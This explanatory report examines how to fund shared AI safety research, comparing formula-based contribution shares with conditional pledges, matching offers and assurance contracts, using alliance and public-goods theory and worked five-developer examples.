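# Funding shared AI safety work: fixed contribution shares or conditional pledges

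## Why shared AI safety work is hard to fund, and the two ways to divide the bill

Shared AI safety work means research, tests and tools that reduce the risks from AI and whose results every developer can use, whoever paid for them. It covers alignment research (getting a model to do what its makers intend), methods for measuring whether a model has dangerous abilities, and testing by people outside the company that built it. Governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, all gain from this work, but each would gain a little more if somebody else paid for it.

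One response is to pool money in a common fund, which needs a rule for dividing the bill. Under a fixed share, a formula sets what each member pays, for example in proportion to its revenue, its computing power or, for a country, its national income. A conditional pledge is a promise to pay that takes effect, or grows, only if others pay too. Which rule is better at getting a few rich, unequal and competing members to join, pay and stay? Most of the evidence comes from outside AI: economic theory, laboratory games, military alliances, international funds and industry consortia.

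### What the money could buy

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI contributed in a personal capacity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which resulted from the meeting, lists work that a shared fund could pay for, including standard tests for harmful behaviour, secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it, ways to verify that a system meets its specification, and tools for monitoring models after release. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning results that a developer would want its rivals to have, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers.

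Much shared AI safety work is close to a public good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude those who didn't pay. For example, if a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons is published online, any developer can run it, including those who didn't help fund it. But producing such work takes computing power, research money and skilled staff, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) notes that when one user takes these, less is left for others. The funders therefore bear the cost of work that also benefits those who didn't pay.

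Market incentives give good reason to expect companies to underspend on shared AI safety work. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A firm that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the usual argument for public research grants. None of these arguments measures the size of the shortfall.

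The market doesn't neglect all safety work equally. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't collect the full value of that work. The downstream companies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another.

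### Two limits on the public-good story

Some safety work also improves products, which gives companies a commercial reason to fund it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more useful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found that 39 percent were on improving human feedback. Two papers were on safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs), one was on deliberately built examples of misaligned models, and none were on risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues expected company incentives to stay weak in those three areas. The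 count is more than two years old and the gaps may have changed, but by the same reasoning, a fund's money still does most where no company has a product reason to spend its own.

The overlap between safety work and product work also makes contributions hard to count. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats capability research, safety research and serving customers as competing uses of the same chips, and notes that outsiders would struggle to tell capability research from safety research. A member that owed the fund a share of its computing power could label ordinary product work as safety work and claim to have met its obligation.

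The other limit is secrecy, because a safety result becomes a public good only when somebody publishes it. *On closed door ai safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collected accounts from current and former staff and confidently concluded that frontier developers keep some safety research to themselves. The reasons it gave were much less certain. Writing a paper takes time, which alone may explain most of the unpublished work. But the post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, while an Anthropic researcher described colleagues as mostly free to publish. When work goes unpublished, separate teams pay for the same discovery more than once. To prevent this, a fund has to require publication, and some members may then keep their best ideas out of it.

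Governments have a harder version of the same problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or enable sabotage. By these criteria, it rates shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems as easier to cooperate on than shared evaluations and infrastructure. This makes a shared fund harder to set up, because evaluations are among the first things it would want to buy. Governments can still share some evaluation work. Their AI safety institutes ran a joint pilot test on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, each of which a single member had already built.

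### Five developers and one fund

Suppose five equal developers can each pay 10 into a fund or pay nothing. Every unit in the fund is worth 0.4 to each developer, whether or not that developer paid. If all five pay, the fund holds 50, and each developer gets safety worth 20, for a net gain of 10. The table shows the other cases.

| Developers that pay | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
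|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A developer that stops paying saves 10 and loses 4 worth of safety, so it gains 6 no matter how many others pay. If each developer considers only its own payoff, nobody pays and all five end up at 0. Benefiting while leaving the cost to others is called free riding, but the term tends to be used for two different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some members pay and others free ride (the middle rows) from cases where nobody pays and so there is no benefit to free ride on.

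The example is a case of a standard formula. In the notation of Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, member $i$ starts with $z_i$, pays $b_i$, and ends with

$$\pi_i = (z_i - b_i) + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j$$

where $N$ is the number of members and $\alpha$ is what each gets back from one unit in the fund. The problem arises when $\alpha < 1$, so that a unit paid returns less than a unit to the payer, while $N\alpha > 1$, so that the group as a whole gains. Here $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $N\alpha$ is 2. (The table counts gains and losses from the starting point, so it leaves out $z_i$.) People who play this game in laboratories pay more than the formula predicts for the purely selfish, at least at first.

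Two of the example's simplifications matter a great deal for AI, and they have opposite effects. The first is that it treats developers as equal. A developer so large that a unit of safety was worth more than 1 to it would pay even if no other developer did, which is the basis of the finding that large members tend to overpay. The second is that it ignores rivalry between developers. A developer that pays 10 has 10 less to spend on staying ahead, and its competitors may count that as a gain.

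Rivalry between developers could add to the free-rider problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outdoing human scientists. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each also wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Catastrophe was more likely in this race than under a common rule on pace. Competition for the prize explained 65 percent of the extra risk when Gan set the risk at full speed to 75 percent, and 44 percent when that risk was 25 percent. One company slowing down alone achieved far less than a rule that bound all three. The inputs are illustrative and the model holds safety effort fixed, so the results don't apply directly to a fund. They do suggest that the 6 a developer gains by staying out is too low for companies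 in a race.

### For and against calling AI safety a global public good

Blomquist, Siegel and their co-authors, 16 researchers at institutions in countries including Britain, the United States and China, examine what follows if governments treat AI safety as a public good, like a stable climate or disease control. There is then an economic case for public funding, because companies bear the cost of safety measures and can't capture the benefit. States also have a reason to coordinate, and can look to working models in climate and health. Treating safety this way also highlights what economists call a privileged group, whose members have enough at stake to provide the good whatever others do. A great power might fund safety standards for its own sake and benefit everyone, but acting alone might also make its rivals race harder.

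One objection in the same paper is that the label can dilute accountability. At present a few developers and states create most of the risk, and people can reasonably tell them to deal with it. If the problem belongs to everyone, it may end up with no one responsible for it. A formula could address this by charging those developers the most. Under open-ended pledges, each giver picks its own amount, so those developers would pay more only if they felt obliged to.

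A second objection is that safety work overlaps with capability work. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, incident reporting, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms separate fairly well from capability work, but that alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check do not. Sharing work from the second group may strengthen a competitor, and the overlap makes room for "safety-washing", where a company presents a capability advance as a safety one. A fund could avoid most of these problems by paying only for the separable work, but it would leave out some of the most important research.

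Companies may also do less of their own research if they expect to give away whatever they find. Poorer countries may see safety requirements written by rich ones as holding back their development. The same complaint in climate talks led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which fits unequal shares better than a flat fee.

The paper also distinguishes three kinds of safety work. In the first, such as building up shared standards, everyone's payments add up and each unit buys the same amount of safety. The five-developer example treats all safety work this way. In the second, safety depends on the weakest member, because one careless developer can endanger everybody. Full participation is close to essential here, and a missing member matters more than a shortfall in money. The third is a single breakthrough, which one well-funded team can deliver for all, so full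 participation is nearly irrelevant. A funding rule that suits one of these last two kinds may be poor for the other.

### Two choices that look like one

People who compare fixed shares with conditional pledges usually change two things at once: whether a formula sets the amount, and whether payment depends on what others do. The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Owed whatever others do | Depends on others |
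|---|---|---|
| **A formula sets the amount** | Each developer pays 1 percent of revenue every year, even if the rest stop. | Each developer pays 1 percent of revenue, but nobody owes anything until all five have signed. |
| **The giver chooses the amount** | A developer promises $20 million because it wants to. | A developer promises one dollar for every two that others pay, up to $50 million. |

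(The matching offer has a formula of a sort inside it, but the giver picked the rate and the ceiling, and no common rule did.)

The top right cell is a fixed share with a minimum participation clause, a rule that an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. In the five-developer example, if the agreement needs all five, a developer that stays out gets 0 instead of 16 because the fund never starts, while joining gets it 10. If the agreement needs only four, one developer again has a reason to stay out, because once four have signed, the fifth gets 16 outside and 10 inside. All of this assumes that the others really would abandon the agreement if too few joined, which may be hard to believe even if a treaty requires it.

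If a pledge-based fund outperforms one with fixed shares, the reason might be that givers chose their own amounts, or that each could wait to contribute until the others had committed. Only the first reason would be evidence against setting shares by formula.

### What counts as success

Participation has three parts: joining the fund, paying what was promised, and staying in. Each needs its own score because a fund can do well on one and badly on another. Every member may sign but half may fall behind on payments, or a fund may collect every dollar for five years and then lose its largest contributor.

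The size of the fund is a further test, since a rule can do well on the other three by setting the payment close to zero. If the payment in the example were cut from 10 to 1, perhaps all five developers would pay, but the fund would hold only 5. If a single developer gave 30 and the other four gave nothing, the fund would buy six times as much safety work, despite much lower participation. A larger fund also doesn't always mean more safety work in total, because a developer might pay in 10 and cut its own published safety research by 10.

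## What the economic theory of alliances predicts about who pays

Critics in the 1960s complained that the United States was paying too much of NATO's costs, and some blamed a lack of responsibility among its allies. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that the same pattern would appear if every government followed its national interest. Defence against a common enemy is a public good because it protects all the allies whoever pays, so the paper's model also applies to other public goods that a few unequal members provide.

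In the model, each member decides how much to spend on defence based on what the others spend. The defence that others provide is free to the member, so it has the same effect as a rise in income, and the member uses part of that rise for things other than defence. So the more the others spend, the less it spends. Olson and Zeckhauser draw a curve for each member showing its best contribution for every possible amount from the rest. The alliance settles where the curves cross, because no member wants to change its own payment at that point.

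### Two unequal developers

Suppose a safety fund of size $G$ is worth $v \ln G$ to a developer, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the fund adds the same benefit. Let $v$ be 80 for a large developer and 20 for a small one. One more unit in the fund is worth $v/G$ to a developer, who keeps paying as long as this exceeds 1, the cost of a unit. If each were the only developer, the large one would pay 80 and the small one 20.

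If both paid those amounts, the fund would hold 100, and the last unit would be worth only 0.8 to the large developer and 0.2 to the small one, so both would cut back. The large one stops cutting when the total reaches 80, but at that size a unit is worth only 0.25 to the small one, so the small one cuts its payment to zero. In general, each developer's best payment is its $v$ minus the other's payment, or zero if that is negative. The only pair of payments that satisfies this rule for both is 80 from the large developer and 0 from the small one.

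A fund of 80 is too small. One more unit costs 1 and is worth 1.25 to the two developers together, but the large one, which would have to pay for it, ignores the 0.25 that goes to the other. The best size for the pair is where their combined benefit from a unit equals its cost:

$$\frac{80}{G} + \frac{20}{G} = 1, \quad \text{so } G = 100$$

A "large" developer here is one that values the fund highly, which isn't always the one with the most money. Olson and Zeckhauser also define size this way. They expect that if two allies are equally rich, the one more worried about the enemy will pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit.

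The small developer pays nothing because the example leaves out income effects, which make a member less willing to give up more when it has already given up a lot. With income effects, small members usually pay something, but still less than their proportional share. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine a country, Big Atlantis, that is exactly twice the size of Little Atlantis and pays twice as much. Both enjoy the same total defence, so another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, but it costs either country the same. Big Atlantis will therefore want to pay more, or Little Atlantis will want to pay less.

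Olson and Zeckhauser allow one exception. In an all-out war, a country may put everything it gains from its allies' efforts back into defence instead of cutting its own effort. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as large numbers of American forces arrived. If a fund started just after a serious AI accident, its members might likewise keep up their contributions for a while as others gave more.

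The large developer probably couldn't make the small one pay by threatening to withdraw. It wants 80 units of safety work whether or not the small one contributes, so it would hurt itself most by carrying out the threat. Olson and Zeckhauser make the same point about alliances. They add that treaties usually don't specify how members will share the costs, which works against the large countries because, once they have signed, they can no longer threaten to leave a small ally undefended. That's a reason to agree on a formula before anyone joins.

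Companies may behave differently from allied countries because a firm often gains when a rival goes bankrupt, while a country loses when an ally falls to the enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that threats mattered more among competing firms for this reason. AI developers are both allies and competitors, so the prediction that large members overpay is less certain for them than for governments.

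### Sharing the cost of each extra unit

As a remedy, Olson and Zeckhauser favoured sharing marginal costs (the cost of each additional unit). If each member pays the same percentage of the cost as it receives of the benefit, all members want the same amount, which is also the best amount for the group. Economists call these percentages Lindahl shares, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. Olson and Zeckhauser also thought that small members could merge, since a merged member takes account of the benefit to all its parts.

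In the example, the large developer gets 80 percent of the benefit. If it pays 80 percent of each unit, it wants the fund to grow until $80/G = 0.8$, which gives a fund of 100. The small developer pays the other 20 percent and also wants a fund of 100, since $20/G = 0.2$ at that size. If they split the cost 50/50, the large developer wants a fund of 160 and the small one wants 40.

Olson and Zeckhauser mention a similar proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested fixing each country's percentage and leaving the total open. A country with a 10 percent share then knows that for every unit it pays for, the others will pay for nine. A fixed percentage therefore creates some of the same incentive to contribute as a matching offer, as long as the other members have to pay.

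But a fair share doesn't by itself secure participation. The table compares three arrangements, counting each developer's benefit minus what it pays.

| Arrangement | Size of fund | Large developer | Small developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 80 | 270.6 | 87.6 | 358.2 |
| They split the whole cost 80/20 | 100 | 288.4 | 72.1 | 360.5 |
| The large one pays for the first 80 and they split the rest 80/20 | 100 | 272.4 | 88.1 | 360.5 |

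The small developer does better outside an 80/20 fund ($20 \ln 80 = 87.6$) than inside it ($20 \ln 100 - 20 = 72.1$). By joining, it would pay 20 to raise the fund from 80 to 100, an increase worth only 4.5 to it.

Both developers would accept the arrangement in the last row. They share the cost of only the units that the large one wouldn't have bought alone, so the small one pays 4 for extra safety worth 4.5. But together they gain only 2.3 from cooperating, and the trouble of negotiating could easily outweigh that. The gain would be larger if the benefit levelled off more slowly than the logarithm. The large developer would also have a reason to understate how much it would have paid alone.

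Lindahl shares have a similar weakness, because they depend on members honestly reporting what the fund is worth to them. If the small developer claimed a $v$ of 10, the fund would shrink to 90 and the developer's payment would halve, leaving it with 80.0 instead of 72.1. It would do even better by claiming zero. A workable formula therefore has to use something outsiders can check, such as revenue.

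Members can also fall behind on the payments a formula sets after joining. The United Nations bills its members according to a scale, and Olson and Zeckhauser expected larger economies to pay a larger share of what they owed. They found this pattern in the 1961 figures, but the relationship was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.40 across 97 members (1 would be a perfect match).

### Benefits that only payers get

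Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust one another a little may provide more defence than allies in complete agreement, because each also arms for purely national ends.

Todd Sandler and several co-authors turned this idea into the joint-product model, in which a single payment buys several kinds of benefit. Sandler and Murdoch give military examples in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (2000). Nuclear weapons that deter an attack on any ally come close to a pure public good. Conventional troops are only partly shared, because an army spread along a longer border is weaker at each point. Britain's fight against terrorism in Northern Ireland mostly benefited Britain.

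The model's predictions depend on what fraction of the total benefit is excludable, meaning that members who don't pay can be shut out of it. When the fraction is close to zero, large members pay a disproportionate share, as in the 1966 model. As it rises, each member's payment comes closer to matching its benefit, and total spending comes closer to the best amount. Sandler and Murdoch argue that NATO moved in this direction after 1967, when it began to rely on conventional forces alongside nuclear ones.

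A fund could attract members by offering benefits that outsiders don't get. The small developer loses 15.5 by joining under the plain 80/20 split, so it would join for a benefit worth 16 to it. Early access to new safety tests might be worth that much. But if outsiders can't run the tests, their models will be less safe, and members bear part of that risk. A vote on what the fund buys, or training for a member's staff, would reward joining without adding to that risk.

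### What to base a share on

A formula could also charge members by their ability to pay or their responsibility for the risk. Suppose the two developers have equal revenue, and the small one, which values the fund less, is careless and creates 60 percent of the risk.

| Basis for the share | Split (large/small) | Fund the large one wants | Fund the small one wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 80/20 | 100 | 100 |
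| Ability to pay | 50/50 | 160 | 40 |
| Responsibility | 40/60 | 200 | 33 |

When shares don't follow benefits, the members disagree about how big the fund should be. If the small developer can veto anything above the size it wants, the fund stops at 40 or 33. The large developer would then add its own spending until the total was back at 80, so the formula would have shifted some of the cost without buying any more safety work.

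Still, benefit is hard to observe, while accountants already measure ability to pay. People can disagree about how steeply contributions should rise with wealth. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou that used British rates of progression as the standard of fairness. By that standard, the United States was paying NATO about the right amount, the larger European members too much and the smaller ones too little.

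Charging by responsibility probably has the strongest moral case. It also gives developers a reason to be careful, if the charge falls when a developer becomes safer. But nobody can yet measure each developer's share of the risk with much confidence, and a charge based on an easy substitute such as computing power would be the same for a careful developer as for a careless one that used as much. Charging by responsibility also means charging the most to developers that may care least about the fund, and they are free to stay out.

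### How many would join

Olson and Zeckhauser take an alliance's membership as given. The economist Scott Barrett asked which countries would join an environmental treaty when no higher authority can make them sign. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. He looked for stable coalitions, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

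In the earlier example, five equal developers can each pay 10 into a fund, and each unit in the fund is worth 0.4 to every developer. Three will pay and two will stay out.

With three payers, each member gains 2. If one left, the other two would stop paying because they would lose 2 each by continuing, and the one that left would end up with 0, so no member wants to leave. An outsider gets 12 while three others pay but would get only 6 as the fourth payer, so no outsider wants to join. A fund with all five is unstable because, if one left, the other four would still gain 6 each by continuing, and the one that left would be better off.

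*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a general rule for games of this kind. The number of payers is the cost of paying divided by what one member's payment is worth to each member, rounded up to the next whole number. Here $10/4 = 2.5$, so three pay. *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) explains that the stable coalition is the smallest one worth running, because only a coalition of that size would collapse if a member left.

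Sharing marginal costs also requires at least three developers. If three split the cost of every unit equally, each pays a third of the cost for a benefit worth 0.4 of it, and so wants to buy more. If only two split it, each pays half, which is more than the benefit is worth to them. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues (2022) also find in theory that partners who share costs equally contribute in full while outsiders free ride.

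The rule has a discouraging consequence, which shows up when the value of a unit changes.

| Value of a unit to each developer | Developers that pay | Total gain if all five paid | Total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.22 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five developers pay only when there is hardly anything to gain. When the work is more valuable, a smaller group gains enough to go ahead without the rest, so the others can safely stay out. The model doesn't determine which developers pay. With a unit worth 0.4, payers get 2 and non-payers get 12, so each developer has a reason to announce early that it won't join and hope that three others will.

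Letting members choose how much to contribute does little to increase participation. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a case with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each new signatory leads the others to cut their pollution further, which rewards joining. Even so, only three sign. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside it. The treaty raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten signed.

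A fund lasts for years, so its members could punish any member that stopped paying. If everyone threatens to stop for good after a single default, in theory any number of patient members can keep cooperating. Barrett objects that they wouldn't carry out the threat. Suppose one of the five developers skips a year, and the agreed penalty is that it pays alone the next year while the other four pay nothing. Each of the four would get 4 by punishing the defaulter, but 10 if they forgave it and all five paid. They would therefore rather forgive, and the defaulter knows it. In a fund of three, each of the other two would get 4 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so the threat is believable.

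Barrett argues that getting members to join and stay is harder than getting them to pay. A member that doesn't pay does, at worst, what it would do if it left, so a threat that stops it from leaving will also make it pay. Barrett applies the theory only to states, because firms that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign a contract and enforce it in court. AI developers could also sign such a contract, which would help to make the signatories pay, but a developer that preferred to free ride still wouldn't sign.

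### Can larger coalitions hold?

In this kind of model, with the usual quadratic benefit and cost curves, at most four countries join a coalition, however many there are. Economists have tried for three decades to get larger coalitions from such models, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of the attempts.

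Allowing for unequal members makes the theory more realistic but doesn't increase predicted participation much. In the model of *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country joins only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own. Equal countries would form a group of three. If the same rule held for developers of sizes 5, 3 and 2, the two largest would join and the smallest would stay out, because joining would raise its own effort sharply and the others' only slightly. Grabisch and colleagues also describe work in which large coalitions of unequal countries hold together, but only by including countries that add little to the common effort.

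Payments between members may help more. Kolstad finds that a coalition is more likely to be stable when its members have similar wealth, and that payments within the coalition can make up for differences in wealth. A fund with one dominant developer could therefore charge the small members less than their share of the benefit.

When the members in Kolstad's model also care about fairness and the total benefit, they contribute more readily, but this makes a smaller group worth running, so the stable coalition shrinks. People don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* found larger coalitions in the laboratory when the benefits were higher, the opposite of Barrett's prediction.

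A fund could also charge members for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can make larger coalitions stable. In the five-developer example, a member of the full fund gains 6 by leaving, so any fee above 6 would keep it in. But the fee does not encourage developers to join, and might deter them.

The main disagreement is about what a member expects the others to do if it leaves. In Barrett's model, a member assumes the others will stay together and do whatever then suits them. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assume instead that the agreement collapses. A developer that left the five would then fall from 10 to 0, so all five would stay.

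Other economists take a position in between and assume that a member considers who else might leave if it does. Whether this foresight keeps the group together can depend on having one more member. If one of the five developers left, a second would follow and three would remain. The first would then get 12, compared with 10 for staying, so it would leave. With six developers, each gets 14 by staying. If one left, others would follow until only three were paying, and those outside would get 12, so all six would stay.

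The threat of collapse would keep all five in the fund, but if one left, the other four would have no reason to end the fund unless something forced them to, such as a binding minimum participation clause.

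## How conditional pledges are meant to work, and when they fail

A minimum participation clause is the simplest way to make one member's payment depend on whether the others join. If the five developers' pact binds nobody until all five have signed, the last developer to decide gets 10 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs.

But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign, meaning that no developer can do better by changing only its own decision. When two or more refuse, one more signature would not start the fund. The five developers can sign or refuse in 32 combinations. Of these, 27 are equilibria, and the fund starts in only one of the 27.

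A developer might sign anyway if signing were free. But suppose signing costs 1 in legal fees and management time. The developer then signs only if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that all the others will sign. If the other four decide independently, each must be at least 56 percent likely to sign. With 20 members and the same cost and gain, the figure would be 89 percent, so this kind of clause suits a small group better.

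If the pledges take effect only when all five developers sign, each developer has a veto. The last one could ask for a favour in return for its signature, and the other four would together give up as much as 40 to save the fund. A lower threshold weakens the bargaining position of a developer that holds out. If each developer is 90 percent likely to sign, the chance of getting all five is 59 percent, and the chance of getting at least four is 92 percent. But with a threshold of four, a developer that expects the other four to sign no longer has a reason to sign, so each developer's likelihood of signing would fall below 90 percent.

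Thresholds may also achieve little if signatories can break their commitments. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid. They played in groups of five and tended to copy neighbours that did better. Agents could sign a commitment that took effect once the number of signatories in the group reached a threshold, and could then keep it or break it. Without fines or rewards, cooperation was about the same as in a game with no commitments, except at a threshold of three. With strong fines for breaking the commitment, thresholds of four and five worked best. These agents imitate rather than plan, so the results are only loosely relevant to five companies that plan and take legal advice.

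### Refunds and bonuses

A developer may refuse to pay because it fears wasting money on a fund that never starts, or because it hopes to benefit from one that others pay for. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) treats these as separate problems. An ordinary assurance contract, the kind used by crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, removes the fear of waste because contributors pay only if enough of them pledge. If the contract requires everyone to pledge, it also removes the chance to free ride. Tabarrok cites Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), among others, for the result that even purely selfish people may then all contribute.

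Many assurance contracts set a target in money rather than signatures, so the target can be met even if some developers pay nothing. Suppose the target is 50, each of the five developers can pledge any amount, and a fund of 50 is worth 20 to each of them. Three could pledge 17, 17 and 16 while the other two pledge nothing. None of the three could then cut its pledge without losing the whole fund.

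Tabarrok's own proposal deals with the equilibrium in which nobody signs by having an organiser promise to pay everyone who signed if the contract fails. The table shows what one developer gets by signing the five-member pact. If it refuses, it gets 0 in every case.

| Terms of the pact | The other four sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signing is free | 10 | 0 |
| Signing costs 1 | 9 | −1 |
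| Signing costs 1, and signers get 2 if the pact fails | 9 | 1 |

Under the terms in the last row, a developer does better by signing, no matter what it expects the others to do. Economists call such a choice dominant, and Tabarrok called the arrangement a dominant assurance contract. The organiser pays no bonus if all five sign, and it loses at most 8, when four sign and one refuses. A foundation or government could guarantee the bonus for much less than the cost of the fund. It should keep the bonus small, because a bonus above 10 would give signers a reason to hope that somebody refuses.

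The guarantee is riskier when the organiser doesn't know what the fund is worth to each member. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. The contract that earns the organiser the most then succeeds only half the time. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* expresses doubt that such contracts can raise much money, because it is usually hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Frontier developers are few enough for an organiser to study each one, but they have good reason to hide how much they would pay.

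Tabarrok also limits the analysis to goods that come in one natural size, like a dike that has to be six feet high to stop a flood. A secure facility for testing models may fit that description, but a programme of alignment research could be useful at half or twice its planned size. For projects that do fit, there is some experimental support. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that the payments, which Tabarrok now calls refund bonuses, worked in laboratory tests.

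### Matching what others pay

Matching suits work that can be done at any scale. The economist Joel Guttman suggested in 1978 that members of a group could first announce how much they would add to each other's payments, then decide how much to pay directly.

If each of the five developers promises 0.4 for every unit that another pays directly, one unit from any developer brings in 1.6 from the other four. The total of 2.6 is worth 1.04 to the developer that paid the first unit, slightly more than the 1 it paid, so all five keep paying until each has spent its 10. If one developer refuses to match, a unit paid by any of the others brings in only 1.2, and the total of 2.2 is worth 0.88 to the payer, so they stop. The developer that refused can still pay directly and collect the others' matches, but it gains at most 0.4 that way, compared with 10 if it had matched like the rest.

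The matching rate has to be between 0.375 and 0.5 for this to work. If it's lower, nobody starts. If it's higher, the other four carry on without the fifth developer's match, so free riding is again the better choice. Real developers would disagree about what a unit of safety work is worth, so they would find it hard to set a rate within such a narrow range.

An outside funder could do the matching instead, but a selfish developer would pay only if the funder added more than 1.5 for each unit the developer paid. The funder would therefore spend more than 75 to get 50 from the five developers.

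Members also have to honour the match afterwards, when each unit they contribute costs them 1 and returns 0.4 to them. In *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) study matching with no central authority to enforce it and work out what members would contribute under different assumptions about how well they can commit.

### Offers that cover every case

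Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designed a more general mechanism, which *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) describes in full. Each party states the most it will pay for every possible level of payment by the others. Its offer can rise as the others pay more, but can't fall. A set of payments is feasible if it asks no party for more than it offered:

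$$a_i \le c_i(a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every party } i$$

Here $a_i$ is what party $i$ pays, $a_{-i}$ is what the others pay, and $c_i$ is party $i$'s offer. The highest feasible set of payments becomes binding.

There is always exactly one highest feasible set of payments. If each party pays the larger of its amounts from any two feasible sets, everyone else is paying at least as much as in either set. Each party's offer therefore still covers its payment, so the combined set is also feasible.

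Suppose three developers each offer 10 if the others pay at least 20 in total, and two more cautious ones each offer 10 if the others pay at least 40. Every condition is met when everyone pays 10, so all five owe 10. If one of the cautious developers withdrew, the other would drop out too, but the remaining three would still owe 10 each, leaving a fund of 30. Unfortunately, the developer that withdrew would get 12, more than it got as a member.

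Each party can make its conditional pledge separately, without negotiating a common treaty. US states have been passing laws that promise their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, once enough other states have made the same promise. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes climate laws on this model. In its example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to 10 gigatonnes a year. Three other countries then each pass a law offering to cut 8 gigatonnes if the world total reaches 30. The four offers total 34 gigatonnes, so they all become binding at once.

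The 2025 paper proves that the mechanism can support good outcomes even when parties plan together. It considers sets of offers that no group of parties could change in a way that benefits everyone in the group. Every outcome of such offers is efficient, meaning that no party can gain without another losing.

That guarantee is limited because an efficient outcome can include free riders. Suppose three of the five developers each offer 10 if the other two in their group do the same, and the remaining two offer nothing. The three can't do better on their own, and the two outsiders, who get 12 each, would lose by paying. Nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so the mechanism can end with the same three-member fund that Barrett's model predicts. If parties change their offers only one at a time, it can also get stuck at any outcome that everyone finds at least as good as no deal, including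 no deal itself.

### Do the parties find a good deal?

The 2025 paper includes a simulation in which three countries take turns revising their offers for 30 years. In nearly all of the 100 runs, they came close to an outcome that no group could improve on. But each country followed a revision rule chosen to suit the mechanism.

Heitzig and colleagues ran a harder test using general-purpose learning programs, as part of a competition on climate cooperation. In the simplest version, two regions decide how far to cut their emissions. With no deal, each cuts 30 percent and their combined payoff is 1.442. The highest possible combined payoff is 1.496, when each cuts 60 percent. They can reach it if each offers to cut 60 percent on the condition that the average cut is 60 percent. The programs reached about 1.47, roughly halfway between the two payoffs.

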